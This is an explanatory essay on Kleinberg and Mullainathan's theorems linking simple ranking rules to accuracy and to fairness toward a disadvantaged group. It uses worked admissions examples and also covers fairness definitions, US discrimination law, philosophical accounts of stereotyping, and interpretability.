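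This example lies outside Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model because the test means different things in the two groups. The example also assumes that the error rates are known. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) addresses that limitation with a method for estimating the frontier from a sample and testing whether a particular algorithm lies on it.

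## Whether the improved rule is fairer

The improved rule is fairer by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's measure because more of the people it admits belong to group D. It is not fairer by other common measures, and the improvement usually requires treating two people with identical records differently because of their group. American law often forbids this when the groups are defined by race or sex.

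### What a share of places leaves out

Equity depends only on how many members of group D get a place, so accepting the weakest member raises it as much as accepting the strongest. Every acceptance also counts as a benefit, so equity rises when a member of group D gets a loan they cannot repay, even if defaulting leaves them worse off.

Some D-members can also lose when equity rises. In the running example, when there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the one-feature rule gives everyone with the first feature a 50% chance of admission. The improved rule raises this to 100% for D-members with both features and lowers it to 49% for everyone else with the first feature. Four times as many D-members lose as gain, but each loss is slight and the total gains are much larger.

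Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't offer equity as a test of whether a procedure is fair. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, lists several definitions that researchers use for that purpose, including these:

- Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group.
- Equal opportunity requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection in each group.
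- Equalized odds also requires unqualified people to have the same chance of selection in each group.
- Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, whatever their group.

Another common standard is calibration by group, which means that people with the same score have the same average productivity in both groups.

The table applies some of these standards to the running example, with places for 37% of applicants. "Qualified" means having both features, which is true of 72% of group A and 2% of group D.

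| Rule | Group D's share of places | Qualified people admitted (A, D) | Unqualified people admitted (A, D) | Calibrated by group | Same treatment for same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 10% | 74%, 74% | 48%, 6% | No | Yes |
| Improved rule | 10.6% | 73%, 100% | 47%, 6% | No | No |
| First feature and group | 0% | 82%, 0% | 53%, 0% | Yes | No |
| Full record, group-blind | 2.7% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Yes | Yes |

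The improved rule does worse than the one-feature rule on two of these standards. The one-feature rule gives qualified people from both groups the same chance, while the improved rule gives those in group D a chance 27 percentage points higher. The improved rule also gives different scores to people with the same record. Someone who defines fairness as equal opportunity or as treating like cases alike would therefore consider it less fair, even though it lowers no qualified person's chances by more than about one percentage point.

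Calibration does little to protect group D here. The rule that uses the first feature and group membership is calibrated, because it scores each group at its own true average, but it gives group D no places. The second theorem shows that an institution has an incentive to adopt this rule.

The full-record rule does best on every standard in the table except group D's share of the places. Agarwal bases his main complaint about equity on cases like this. He argues that any good measure of fairness should count a perfectly accurate rule as perfectly fair, and equity does not. He also rejects measures based only on the size of the gap between two groups' error rates, because they treat a gap that hurts the disadvantaged group as no worse than one that helps it.

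Agarwal's complaint is a good reason not to use equity as a complete definition of fairness. But his own requirement rules out any objection to a perfectly accurate rule, however few places group D gets. If only 2% of group D are qualified because their schools had less money, many people would still see something unfair in the result. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes removing bias that an algorithm has introduced from using an algorithm to reduce disadvantage that already exists. Equity is better suited to the second task.

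Cofone also points out that a model's accuracy is always relative to the outcome it predicts. An employer who wants good employees may train a model to find applicants who resemble its current staff. Even a model that does this perfectly could be unfair and bad at finding good employees. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by assuming that productivity is exactly what the institution wants, but a real institution can't assume this.

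### Rules that ignore group

The improved rule in the running example uses group membership. An institution can't get the same benefits by switching to the fully accurate group-blind rule, because under the disadvantage condition that rule gives group D the smallest share that any group-blind rule can.

To see why, let $s(x)$ be group D's share of the applicants with record $x$. Since $\rho(x)$ is the ratio of A-members to D-members with that record,

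$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \rho(x)}.$$

The disadvantage condition says that $\rho$ rises with productivity, so $s$ falls with productivity. A group-blind rule gives A-members and D-members with the same record the same chance of admission. If $a(x)$ is the fraction of all applicants whom the rule admits with record $x$, then on average a share $s(x)$ of them belong to group D, and

$$W(r) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_x a(x)\,s(x), \qquad \sum_x a(x) = r.$$

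At every admission rate, $W(r)$ is smallest when the institution fills its places from the records with the lowest $s(x)$. These are the most productive records, and the fully accurate rule fills its places from them first.

The common belief that simple rules are fairer is therefore partly correct. Among group-blind rules, a simple rule is never less equitable than the fully accurate one. In the essay example, the college gives group D 20 places if it reads no essays and 13 if it reads them all.

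In the running example, no group-blind rule can improve on the simple one, even if it splits records at random. When there are places for half the applicants, the one-feature rule admits the most productive half, so any rule that is at least as efficient must admit the same people. With fewer places, a group-blind rule can only choose between applicants with both features, of whom 2.7% belong to group D, and applicants with just the first, of whom 31% do. Admitting more applicants with both features raises efficiency and lowers equity, and admitting more with just the first does the opposite. With places for more than half, the same conflict arises between the two records that lack the first feature. The guaranteed improvement in this example therefore depends on using group membership.

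The essay example is similar. It has only two types of applicant, strong writers and weak writers, and group D has a larger share of the weak ones. No group-blind rule can beat the lottery on both accuracy and fairness, because admitting more strong writers always means admitting fewer D-members.

With three types, a group-blind improvement may be possible. Suppose that each type makes up a third of the applicants:

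| Type | Productivity | Group D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 49% |
| High | 1 | 10% |

The disadvantage condition holds because group D's share falls at each higher level of productivity. A lottery has an efficiency of 0.533 and an equity of 36.3% at every admission rate. Suppose the institution instead ranks the middle type first and draws lots among the rest, who have an average productivity of 0.5.

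| Admission rate | Lottery | Middle type first |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.533, 36.3% | 0.600, 49.0% |
| Two thirds | 0.533, 36.3% | 0.550, 39.5% |
| Everyone | 0.533, 36.3% | 0.533, 36.3% |

The new rule is both more accurate and fairer at every admission rate below 100%, because the middle type is more productive than average but has almost as many D-members as the low type.

This generalizes to any cell of a group-blind rule. Plot each record in the cell as a point, with productivity on one axis and group D's share on the other. If all the points lie on a straight line, any subset of the cell with higher average productivity has a lower share of D-members, so splitting the cell without regard to group cannot help. This is always the case when the cell leaves just one feature open, because it then has only two points. If there are three or more points that are not all on one line, the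 cell's average lies strictly inside the shape they form. Some mix of the records is then slightly above average on both measures, and the institution can rank a small part of the cell with that mix just ahead of the rest.

Three or more records will rarely line up exactly, so group-blind improvements may be common for rules that drop several features. But the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and they may be tiny. They can also be strange and hard to defend to the people being ranked, even though they ignore group membership. In the example above, the institution ranks its best applicants behind people who are only 60% as productive, and lumps them with people who are not productive at all. This also hurts the D-members among the best applicants.

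The fully accurate group-blind rule clearly helps in one situation, when the college has been using group membership against group D. If the college reads no essays and puts group A first, group D gets none of the 40 places. Reading everyone's essays and ignoring group raises average productivity from 92 to 100 and gives group D 13 places. Both productivity and group D's share of places also improve at every other admission rate below 100%.

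### An admissions study

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already studied the use of group membership with the economists Jens Ludwig and Ashesh Rambachan. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the four argued that a preference for fairness should not change how an institution makes its predictions. They wrote that the institution should predict as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then apply its preference when it uses the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups.

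*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes how they tested this with data from a nationally representative survey of American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. The sample was 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college and took part in the survey's final round in 2000. The researchers used information from high school, including standardized tests in four subjects, to predict whether each student's college grade point average would fall below 2.75. They did not have SAT or ACT scores.

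They compared three ways of making the prediction. One ignored race, another first adjusted the high school data so that Black and White students had the same average on every measure, and the third used race as a predictor. For each, they ranked Black and White students separately and simulated admitting a class by taking the best from each list. The table shows how many Black students a college could admit if it held the share of the class with low grades at 14%.

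| Prediction method | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Ignores race | 7% |
| Adjusts the high school data | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

Black students were about 10% of the sample. The race-aware method did better because the high school measures predicted college grades differently for Black and White students. The race-blind method put some students in the second-riskiest tenth, while the race-aware method correctly put them in the safest tenth. A college that relied on the race-blind method would have rejected some strong Black students and admitted weaker ones in their place.

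The study gives good evidence that ignoring race can make predictions worse in a way that harms Black students. It is weaker evidence for the first theorem, which assumes that a record means the same thing in both groups, because that assumption evidently did not hold here. The simulated college used separate lists in all three cases, so the study does not compare a race-blind admissions policy with a race-aware one. The sample contains only people who went to college, not everyone who applied, and 469 Black students is a small number from which to learn a separate pattern.

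The study's advice also suggests an alternative to the improved rule: an institution that knew the full record could rank the two groups separately and admit enough people from the top of each list to reach the same equity. In the running example, with places for a quarter of the applicants, the improved rule has an efficiency of 0.745 and an equity of 11.8%. Separate ranking would reach that equity with an efficiency of 0.92, so an institution that can see the full record and is willing to use group membership can do much better than a small repair to a simple rule. However, it would then knowingly reject some A-members with a productivity of 1 to admit D-members with a productivity close to 0. The improved rule never scores a D-member above that person's true productivity to fill a quota.

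### Two applicants with the same record

The improved rule ranks a D-member with both features ahead of an A-member with both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this by arguing that it repairs harm that simplification has done to group D.

We can check this defense by comparing people's chances of admission under three rules, with places for a quarter of the applicants.

| Applicant | Full record, group-blind | First feature only | Improved rule |
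|---|---|---|---|
| Group D, both features | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| Group A, both features | 68% | 50% | 49% |
| Either group, first feature only | 0% | 50% | 49% |

Simplification lowers strong D-members' chances from 68% to 50%, but it lowers strong A-members' chances by the same amount, and there are 36 times as many of them. The improved rule more than makes up the loss for the strong D-members and does nothing for the strong A-members. Simplification also raised group D's overall share of places from 2.7% to 10%. So the repair argument explains why strong D-members deserve something better than the simple rule, but not why they deserve it more than equally strong A-members.

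A better argument for the preference is based on the disadvantage itself. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* compares two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, one from a rich suburb of Chicago with some of the country's best public schools and the other from a poor neighborhood with one of the city's highest homicide rates. The second applicant has almost certainly had to overcome more to get the same score. If that makes the applicant likely to do better in college, taking account of background makes the prediction more accurate. If it doesn't, a college might still think that the second applicant deserves the place more, or that admitting such people makes society more equal. Only these last two reasons apply in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, where equal records always mean equal productivity.

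The way the rule works also makes its preference for group D milder. A college that reads only group D's essays ranks someone it knows to be excellent ahead of people whose essays it hasn't read. It never favors a D-member over someone else whose essay it has also found excellent. Because strong D-members are rare in the running example, each of the others loses only about one percentage point when the rule promotes them.

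An A-member with an excellent essay could object that the college chose not to read it. Group membership is also only a rough guide to disadvantage, since some A-members will have gone to poor schools and some D-members to good ones. The applicant who loses a place usually did nothing to cause group D's disadvantage. Applicants could also claim a right to be treated as individuals, but this objection applies to the simple rule as well.

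On balance, the preference is easier to defend if the college defines the group by the disadvantage itself, such as having attended a badly funded school, rather than by race or sex, because the reason for the preference then applies to every member of the group. It is also easier to defend if reading everyone's essays would be too expensive. If the college can afford to read them all, it needs another reason not to, and the only one in the model is that reading them would give group D fewer places.

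### The law in the United States

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a requirement that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, without an adequate justification. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives an example of each. A firm whose algorithm favors men because women have tended to leave sooner engages in disparate treatment, even if the prediction is correct. A state government whose algorithm favors graduates of prestigious colleges, and so selects fewer Black applicants, may have to justify the disparate impact.

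When the groups are races or sexes, the ban on disparate treatment stops an institution from acting on the incentive in the second theorem. But the ban generally protects members of every race and both sexes, so it also hinders use of the improved rule from the first theorem. The institution can still use the simple group-blind rule, even though a better rule is possible according to that theorem.

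College admissions used to be a partial exception, because the Supreme Court let colleges consider race to build a diverse student body. In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Court ruled the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they judge each applicant as an individual. A college can therefore read everybody's essays, but reading only those from one race would very likely be unlawful. The separate lists in the 2018 study would face the same legal problem.

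Since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An institution has more freedom if group D consists of people from poor areas or badly funded schools, since these are not protected characteristics. Even then, it may face legal problems if it chose the areas for their racial makeup.

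Using race to build an algorithm does not always amount to a racial preference. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, asks whether developers who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people discriminate against White people. Some scholars assume that they do and try to justify the practice as affirmative action. But a developer can use data on race to check a rule for bias without making race an input to the finished rule. Kim also notes that discarding such data makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

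The law on disparate impact has changed more recently. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further for credit, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule expressly removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. KPMG reports that the CFPB reasoned that the Act's wording does not authorize this kind of liability.

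The CFPB had never taken this position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

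The same rule restricts special-purpose credit programs, through which lenders can offer credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. These programs were one of the clearest legal ways for lenders to adopt something like the improved rule, so restricting them makes it harder to favor a disadvantaged group deliberately. The CFPB's rule also reduces the pressure on lenders to avoid unintentional harm to such groups.

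An executive order or a credit regulation cannot repeal Title VII, which expressly allows workers to sue over disparate impact. The worker must first show that a hiring practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

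The first theorem may not help the worker at that last stage. It shows that every simple rule has a better alternative, but that alternative may score people partly by their race or sex, in which case an employer can reply that adopting it would be illegal. The worker needs a group-blind alternative, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In a case like the running example, the worker has none to offer unless they can persuade a court to accept some loss of accuracy.

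Where a group-blind alternative exists, someone still has to find it, and legal scholars, including some whom Cofone cites, have argued that before companies deploy an algorithm, they should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones. Such a search is practical because a company can use data on race or sex to compare models of similar accuracy without using race or sex as an input to the final model.

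Algorithms also make the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness easier to see. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* compares two hypothetical hiring algorithms. One selects workers who are 1% more productive but hires 10% fewer minority workers. Many people would find choosing that algorithm hard to justify, but they might judge differently if it raised productivity by 10% and reduced minority hiring by 1%. A court or a company would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up, but it could base the decision on actual figures.

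## Stereotypes and being treated as an individual

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that their theorems also apply when people sort applicants into categories, as they did long before they had algorithms. If stereotyping means grouping together people one could tell apart and treating them similarly, then using a simple rule to assess applicants is stereotyping. Requiring an algorithm to use a simpler model therefore amounts to requiring it to construct stereotypes from the data. They conclude that where one group is disadvantaged, every way of stereotyping increases inequity.

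The argument depends on human categories resembling the model's cells, and the psychology behind the "red cars" example suggests that they do. A person needs only one mental model to think about red cars, but several to think about things that are red or are cars (red cars, other red things, and cars of other colors). Mullainathan had earlier worked with economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer on "coarse thinking", in which people draw the same inference in every situation they put in the same category.

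This research supports the way the model groups people into cells, but the theorems also require each cell's score to be its true average, and people's expectations may be far from that. The conclusion about inequity is also too strong. In the essay example, group D gets more places when the college ignores both essays and group membership than when it reads everything. Stereotyping in this broad sense increases inequity only compared with some better rule, which may have to use group membership.

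### What stereotyping adds to averaging

Most people use the word "stereotype" more narrowly. The philosopher Lawrence Blum points out that it normally means a widely held and widely recognized image of a socially salient group, not just any generalization. By that standard, a college that ignores both essays and group membership lumps people together without stereotyping anyone, because "applicants with these grades" is not a social group. The college begins stereotyping when it starts to expect a productivity of 92 from group A and 86 from group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem shows that ignoring essays gives a college that cares only about accuracy a reason to do this. This is a better argument against simplification than one based on the broad definition, because it doesn't require calling every category a stereotype.

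Stereotypes can be true, though they are often false, whereas the model's scores are always true averages. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, notes that stereotypes often take the form of generic statements, such as "women are empathetic", which can be true despite many exceptions. Stegenga (2018) argues that stereotypes are conditional probabilities, which would make them very similar to the model's scores. If productivity is a yes-or-no matter, a cell's average is the probability that someone in it is productive.

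However, generic statements are vaguer than scores. Beeghly describes an account on which some are true as long as the trait is more common inside the group than outside it. On that account, "D-members write weak essays" would be true in the essay example, where the rates are 70% in group D and 40% in group A. It would also be true if the rates were 41% and 40%, so someone who believes the statement could easily overestimate the difference. Better information about the group would correct that mistake but not remove the harm in the theorems, which comes from lumping people together even when the averages are right. An employer can lump people together without ill will. Hinsch notes in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that statistical discrimination need not involve false beliefs or objectionable attitudes.

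Another common complaint is that stereotypes resist evidence. Beeghly calls a view "diachronically stubborn" if it resists change over time. A cell's score does change with the group. If schools improve and more D-members write strong essays, the average rises and so does the score. But the score doesn't respond at all to what an individual applicant writes if nobody reads the essay, even if it is brilliant.

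Beeghly doubts that stubbornness is necessary for stereotyping to be wrong. In 1965, employees at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, refused to serve anyone who looked gay, on the assumption that such customers were troublemakers. The employees would have wronged those customers even if they had been willing to change their minds after getting to know them, because the judgment itself was demeaning. A score of 86 need not be demeaning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results therefore cover only one part of stereotyping. They show that lumping people together can leave a disadvantaged group with fewer places even when the beliefs behind it are accurate, up to date and free of contempt.

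### Two applicants with the same grades

*Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of a well-qualified woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children, but whom an employer might judge by what other women do. In the paper's words, she may say, "Don't judge me by my group!" It isn't obvious that a finer rule, one that uses more information about each person, would meet her complaint, though the complaint sounds like a demand for one. Such a rule would still put people into classes, only smaller ones.

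Two applicants from the essay example help test what philosophers have said about this. One is a D-member with a strong essay, and the other is an A-member with a weak one. The table gives their chances of getting one of the 40 places.

| Rule | Group D, strong essay | Group A, weak essay |
|---|---|---|
| Read every essay | 89% | 0% |
| Read no essays, ignore group | 40% | 40% |
| Read no essays, use group | 0% | 80% |
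| Read only group D's essays | 100% | 29% |

When the college stops reading essays, the D-applicant loses and the A-applicant gains, but neither is typical of their group. Group D has 35 weak writers, more than twice its number of strong ones, and the weak writers' chances rise from 0% to 40% if the college reads no essays and ignores group.

### Schauer's defense of generalizing

In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalizations that are statistically sound, even if they have exceptions. He rejects "spurious" ones, which have no statistical support. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he observes that most people accept generalization when insurers use it to set drivers' rates.

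Schauer gives three main reasons for relying on generalizations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, according to Stein's review of the same title. Sound generalizations are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, because assessors choose and weigh facts in idiosyncratic ways. Generalizations are also cheaper, and people tend to see them as more uniform and fair.

Schauer also argues that individual assessment is a kind of generalization. Liu and Liang (2020) quote his remark that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". They give the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie", which seems to be direct evidence that the two are a couple but depends on the generalization that people usually reserve the word for their partners. Similarly, an essay helps predict how an applicant will do only if strong writers generally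 do well. On Schauer's view, a finer rule still generalizes, but over smaller classes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's fully accurate rule avoids generalizing only because they assume that everyone with the same record is equally productive.

Schauer's point about accuracy can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose that the college reads every essay, but its readers classify only a fraction $q$ of the essays correctly in each group. Of the essays they call strong, the fraction that really are strong is

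$$\frac{45q}{45q + 55(1-q)}.$$

If the college draws its 40 students from this pile, their average productivity exceeds 92 only when the fraction is above 60%, which requires $q$ to be above about 65%. If the readers are worse than that, the college would get a more productive class by skipping the essays and putting group A first.

Even an accurate generalization can be hard to accept when it decides a single case. Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators and 499 tickets in the ticket box, so that any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. That seems to meet the usual standard of proof in a civil court, yet Cohen thinks it would be profoundly unjust to hold a spectator liable on that evidence alone. A statistician might instead charge every spectator about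 half the price of a ticket. If tickets cost $1, the organizers would recover the $501 they had lost, but the 499 people who had already paid would be charged again.

A college could try something similar. Sixty percent of A-members and 30% of D-members write strong essays, so it could skip reading the essays and hold a lottery in which each A-member has twice the chance of each D-member. Each group would get as many places as if the college had read every essay (about 13 for group D), but many of the wrong people would get in. The D-applicant with the strong essay would have a 27% chance of admission instead of 89%, and the A-applicant with the weak one would have a 53% chance instead of none.

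According to Times Higher Education's *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, another review of the book, Schauer holds that people disadvantaged by a category have no grounds for complaint. That is plausible if the college can't afford to read essays or reads them badly. But if it could read them well and cheaply, Schauer's own reasons support the D-applicant's complaint that the college chose a worse generalization than it needed to. The A-applicant has no similar complaint if the college starts reading essays, because they had a chance only while the college knew less.

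### Using all the available information

Beeghly quotes a definition from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 article on statistical discrimination. Under this definition, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical".

Treating applicants as individuals doesn't always require a finer rule. A college that has no essays, and would find them very expensive to obtain, may treat both applicants as individuals without them. But if it already has the essays and could easily read them, ignoring them fails to treat either applicant as an individual, including the A-applicant who benefits.

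The definition has an awkward consequence in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model. When the essays are unavailable, group membership becomes relevant, and the college may well know it. A college that cares only about accuracy would then have to consider the D-applicant's group to treat them as an individual, and they would have no chance of a place. Reading only group D's essays would guarantee this applicant a place, but it doesn't meet the definition. The college would be ignoring the A-applicant's essay and entering weak writers from group D in the lottery as though nobody had read their essays.

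Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that failing to treat someone as an individual is wrong in itself. Beeghly explains that he thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. She adds that a person who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but does nothing unethical. The definition of treating something as an individual doesn't explain why people deserve more attention than cups, so some other moral principle has to explain it.

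### Respect for people's choices

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson bases his account on respect. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he distinguishes a thin and a thick sense of treating people as individuals. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, using narrower classes. A town can do this for dogs by testing each animal instead of banning a breed. In the thick sense, it means respecting a person's individuality, which he understands as their autonomy, or capacity to shape their own life.

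This respect requires giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how a person has used that capacity, and predicting their choices in a way that leaves them room to choose. As Eidelson (2013) had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals*, it doesn't require giving up generalization.

On this account, it matters which facts a finer rule adds. An essay shows something of an applicant's effort and choices, so a college that ignores a submitted essay fails to respect the applicant. A rule that divided applicants into hundreds of small classes by height, birthplace and parents' income would be much finer but might be no more respectful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems do not distinguish between these kinds of facts, because a feature matters in their model only through its relation to productivity and group.

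Facts that people didn't choose can still help interpret their choices. Eidelson discusses graduate applicants who formed mentoring relationships with professors. Professors are more likely to respond to White men who seek such relationships, so the same record may understate other students' initiative. Kleinberg and Mullainathan exclude such cases by assuming that a record means the same thing in both groups.

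Eidelson's account best explains why leaving an essay unread seems worse than, say, leaving a birthplace unrecorded. It also implies that the A-applicant has as strong a claim as the D-applicant to have their essay read, even though the A-applicant would lose their chance of a place as a result. Reading only group D's essays therefore respects only the D-applicant.

Beeghly argues that Eidelson's account misses some wrongful stereotyping. She imagines a man on a bus who passes a gay-rights protest and silently judges the protesters to be degenerates. He can't get off to learn about them, so he has no reasonable way to get evidence of their choices, and he might still accept that they are capable of choosing. He can therefore satisfy Eidelson's conditions while plainly wronging them. Eidelson doesn't claim that every wrong of discrimination is a failure to treat people as individuals, so the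 example limits the use of his account more than it refutes it. A college could likewise read every essay with respect and still leave in place the unequal schooling that gave group D fewer strong writers.

### What coarse rules protect

A rule that uses more information about people also intrudes more on their privacy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention the cost of collecting data as a reason to measure fewer variables, but their measures of efficiency and equity don't include applicants' loss of privacy.

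A strict improvement on a simple rule always requires more information about at least some applicants, either another feature or their group. A simple rule already ranks its cells by their true averages, so an institution that knows only each applicant's cell can't choose a more productive set of people. If privacy counts as a third measure, the simple rule may no longer be worse overall.

The loss of privacy could also fall mainly on the people the better rule is meant to help. If the college reads only group D's essays, only D-members have to write them and perhaps prove their disadvantage by disclosing their family's income or history.

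Fine distinctions can also be arbitrary. In the running example, the fully accurate rule ranks people with only the first feature above those with only the second, although both groups have productivities barely above 0. With real measurements, a gap like that could be mostly noise. Suppose essay marks have a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one essay is truly one point better than another. The better essay will get the higher mark only about 56% of the time. Giving both writers the same score and drawing lots would be almost as accurate, and the college wouldn't have to tell the loser that their essay was worse. Eidelson similarly notes that case-by-case assessment may not be worth the trouble when mistakes do little harm.

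But a coarse rule doesn't always protect privacy. A college that reads no essays has a reason to find out about applicants' backgrounds. If it read every essay, it could do without this information and remove the applicants' names. Beeghly grades her own students anonymously, and points out that fairness can require treating people as numbers. In the model, a college that read essays anonymously would give the D-applicant with the strong essay an 89% chance of a place without knowing the applicant's group.

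## Whether the theorem sets interpretability against fairness

*On Fairness and Interpretability* (Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose, 2021) draws a broader conclusion from the first theorem. It starts from the familiar view that fairness and interpretability are each in tension with accuracy, then adds, citing Kleinberg and Mullainathan, that these tensions are "in different directions". If making a simple rule more complex can make it both fairer and more accurate, and complex rules are harder to understand, then fairness and interpretability are also in tension with each other.

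The passage takes up only a few sentences of a short position paper, most of which is about combining the two goals. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- Every simple rule has an alternative that is both more accurate and fairer.
- Interpretable rules are simple in the sense that the theorem requires.
- The better alternative is always less interpretable.

If all three premises are true, anyone who insists on an interpretable rule gives up some fairness they could have had without losing accuracy. The first is the theorem itself, where fairness means group D's share of the places. The other two don't follow from it, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't assert them in this general form. They describe simplification as only one of the standard ways to make a model interpretable, and expect that other definitions of simplicity might give different results.

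### Accuracy still trades against equity

When an institution stops simplifying, accuracy and fairness go together only up to a point. A rule is unbeatable if no other rule strictly improves on it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every rule there is an unbeatable one that is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate. But there can be many unbeatable rules, and some are more accurate while others admit more members of group D.

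The running example has at least two. One is the fully accurate group-blind rule. To get the other, start with the one-feature rule and keep making the kinds of move used in the proof, until there are six cells in this order:

1. members of group D with both features
2. members of group A with both features, together with members of group D with only the first
3. members of group A with only the first feature
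4. members of group D with only the second feature
5. members of group A with only the second feature, together with members of group D with neither
6. members of group A with neither feature

The table gives efficiency first and then equity.

| Admission rate | One feature | Six cells | Fully accurate, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.74, 10% | 0.91, 19.0% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.74, 10% | 0.90, 13.6% | 1.00, 2.7% |
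| 0.37 | 0.74, 10% | 0.90, 12.4% | 1.00, 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% |

No rule can beat the six-cell rule on both productivity and places for group D. We can show this by giving each person admitted points equal to their productivity, plus one point if they belong to group D. D-members with both features are worth two points. A-members with both features and D-members with only the first are worth one, and nobody else is worth more than one. (Making the bonus very slightly less than one point accounts for the productivities just above 0.) The six-cell rule admits these people first, so its total is as high as possible at every admission rate up to 41%. A rule that did better on both measures would need a higher total, so none exists at these rates. Between 41% and 50%, the six-cell rule has the highest possible efficiency. A similar count with a smaller bonus proves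 the claim for rates above 50%.

An institution with places for a quarter of the applicants therefore still has to choose between efficiency and group D's share of the places after giving up simple rules. Moving from the six-cell rule to the fully accurate one raises efficiency from 0.90 to 1 but reduces group D's share from 13.6% to 2.7%.

### A better rule in three lines

The six-cell rule takes some effort to follow. The first improvement on the one-feature rule does not:

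1. Admit members of group D with both features.
2. Then admit everyone else with the first feature.
3. Then admit everyone without it.

Anyone who can understand the one-feature rule can understand this one, but it isn't simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense. The group "everyone else with the first feature" includes A-members whether or not they have the second feature, but only D-members who lack it.

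Researchers often treat rules of this form as interpretable. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) list decision trees, rule sets, points systems and rule lists, which are chains of "if" and "else if" statements, as inherently interpretable models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give short decision lists as an example their definition covers. The definition does cover them if each line tests a single feature, because "else" then means the opposite value of that feature. If a line tests two features, "else" can cover three of the four combinations, and no simple cell covers exactly three.

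The premise that better rules are less interpretable is therefore true here only in a weak sense, since the better rule is one line longer. A single improvement never needs more than one extra line, because the construction in the proof adds at most one cell. That line can be awkward, such as "admit a random nine-tenths of the D-members with this record". The improvement can also be tiny, and the theorem does not show how many lines it would take to get most of the available gain.

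However, interpretability also includes being able to understand why a rule gave a particular result, and the improved rule is worse in this respect. An A-member with both features may ask why they rank the same as people who have only one. The institution would have to answer that it looks at the second feature only for group D. Under the one-feature rule, it could answer that it judges everyone on the same feature.

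The theorem also covers many rules that nobody would call simple. Its general version applies to every group-blind rule that puts unequal people in the same cell, whatever the shape of its cells. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, a group-blind rule could give 1,022 of the 1,024 possible records a cell each and put the last two together. Hardly anyone could keep that rule in their head, yet another rule strictly improves on it. The fully accurate rule in the running example takes only four short lines, and no rule improves on it. A rule is therefore vulnerable because it gives unequal people the same score, not because it is interpretable.

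### Interpretable without being simple

Points systems and other linear scores are easy to follow, but the theorem does not cover them because they need not group people together or score them at their true averages. The same is true of additive models, which fit a separate curve to each fact and add up the results. If every fact is a yes or a no, each curve has only two points and the model is just a linear score. With a fact like age, the curve can show patterns that a straight line cannot. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, where the risk should fall with age and then level off.

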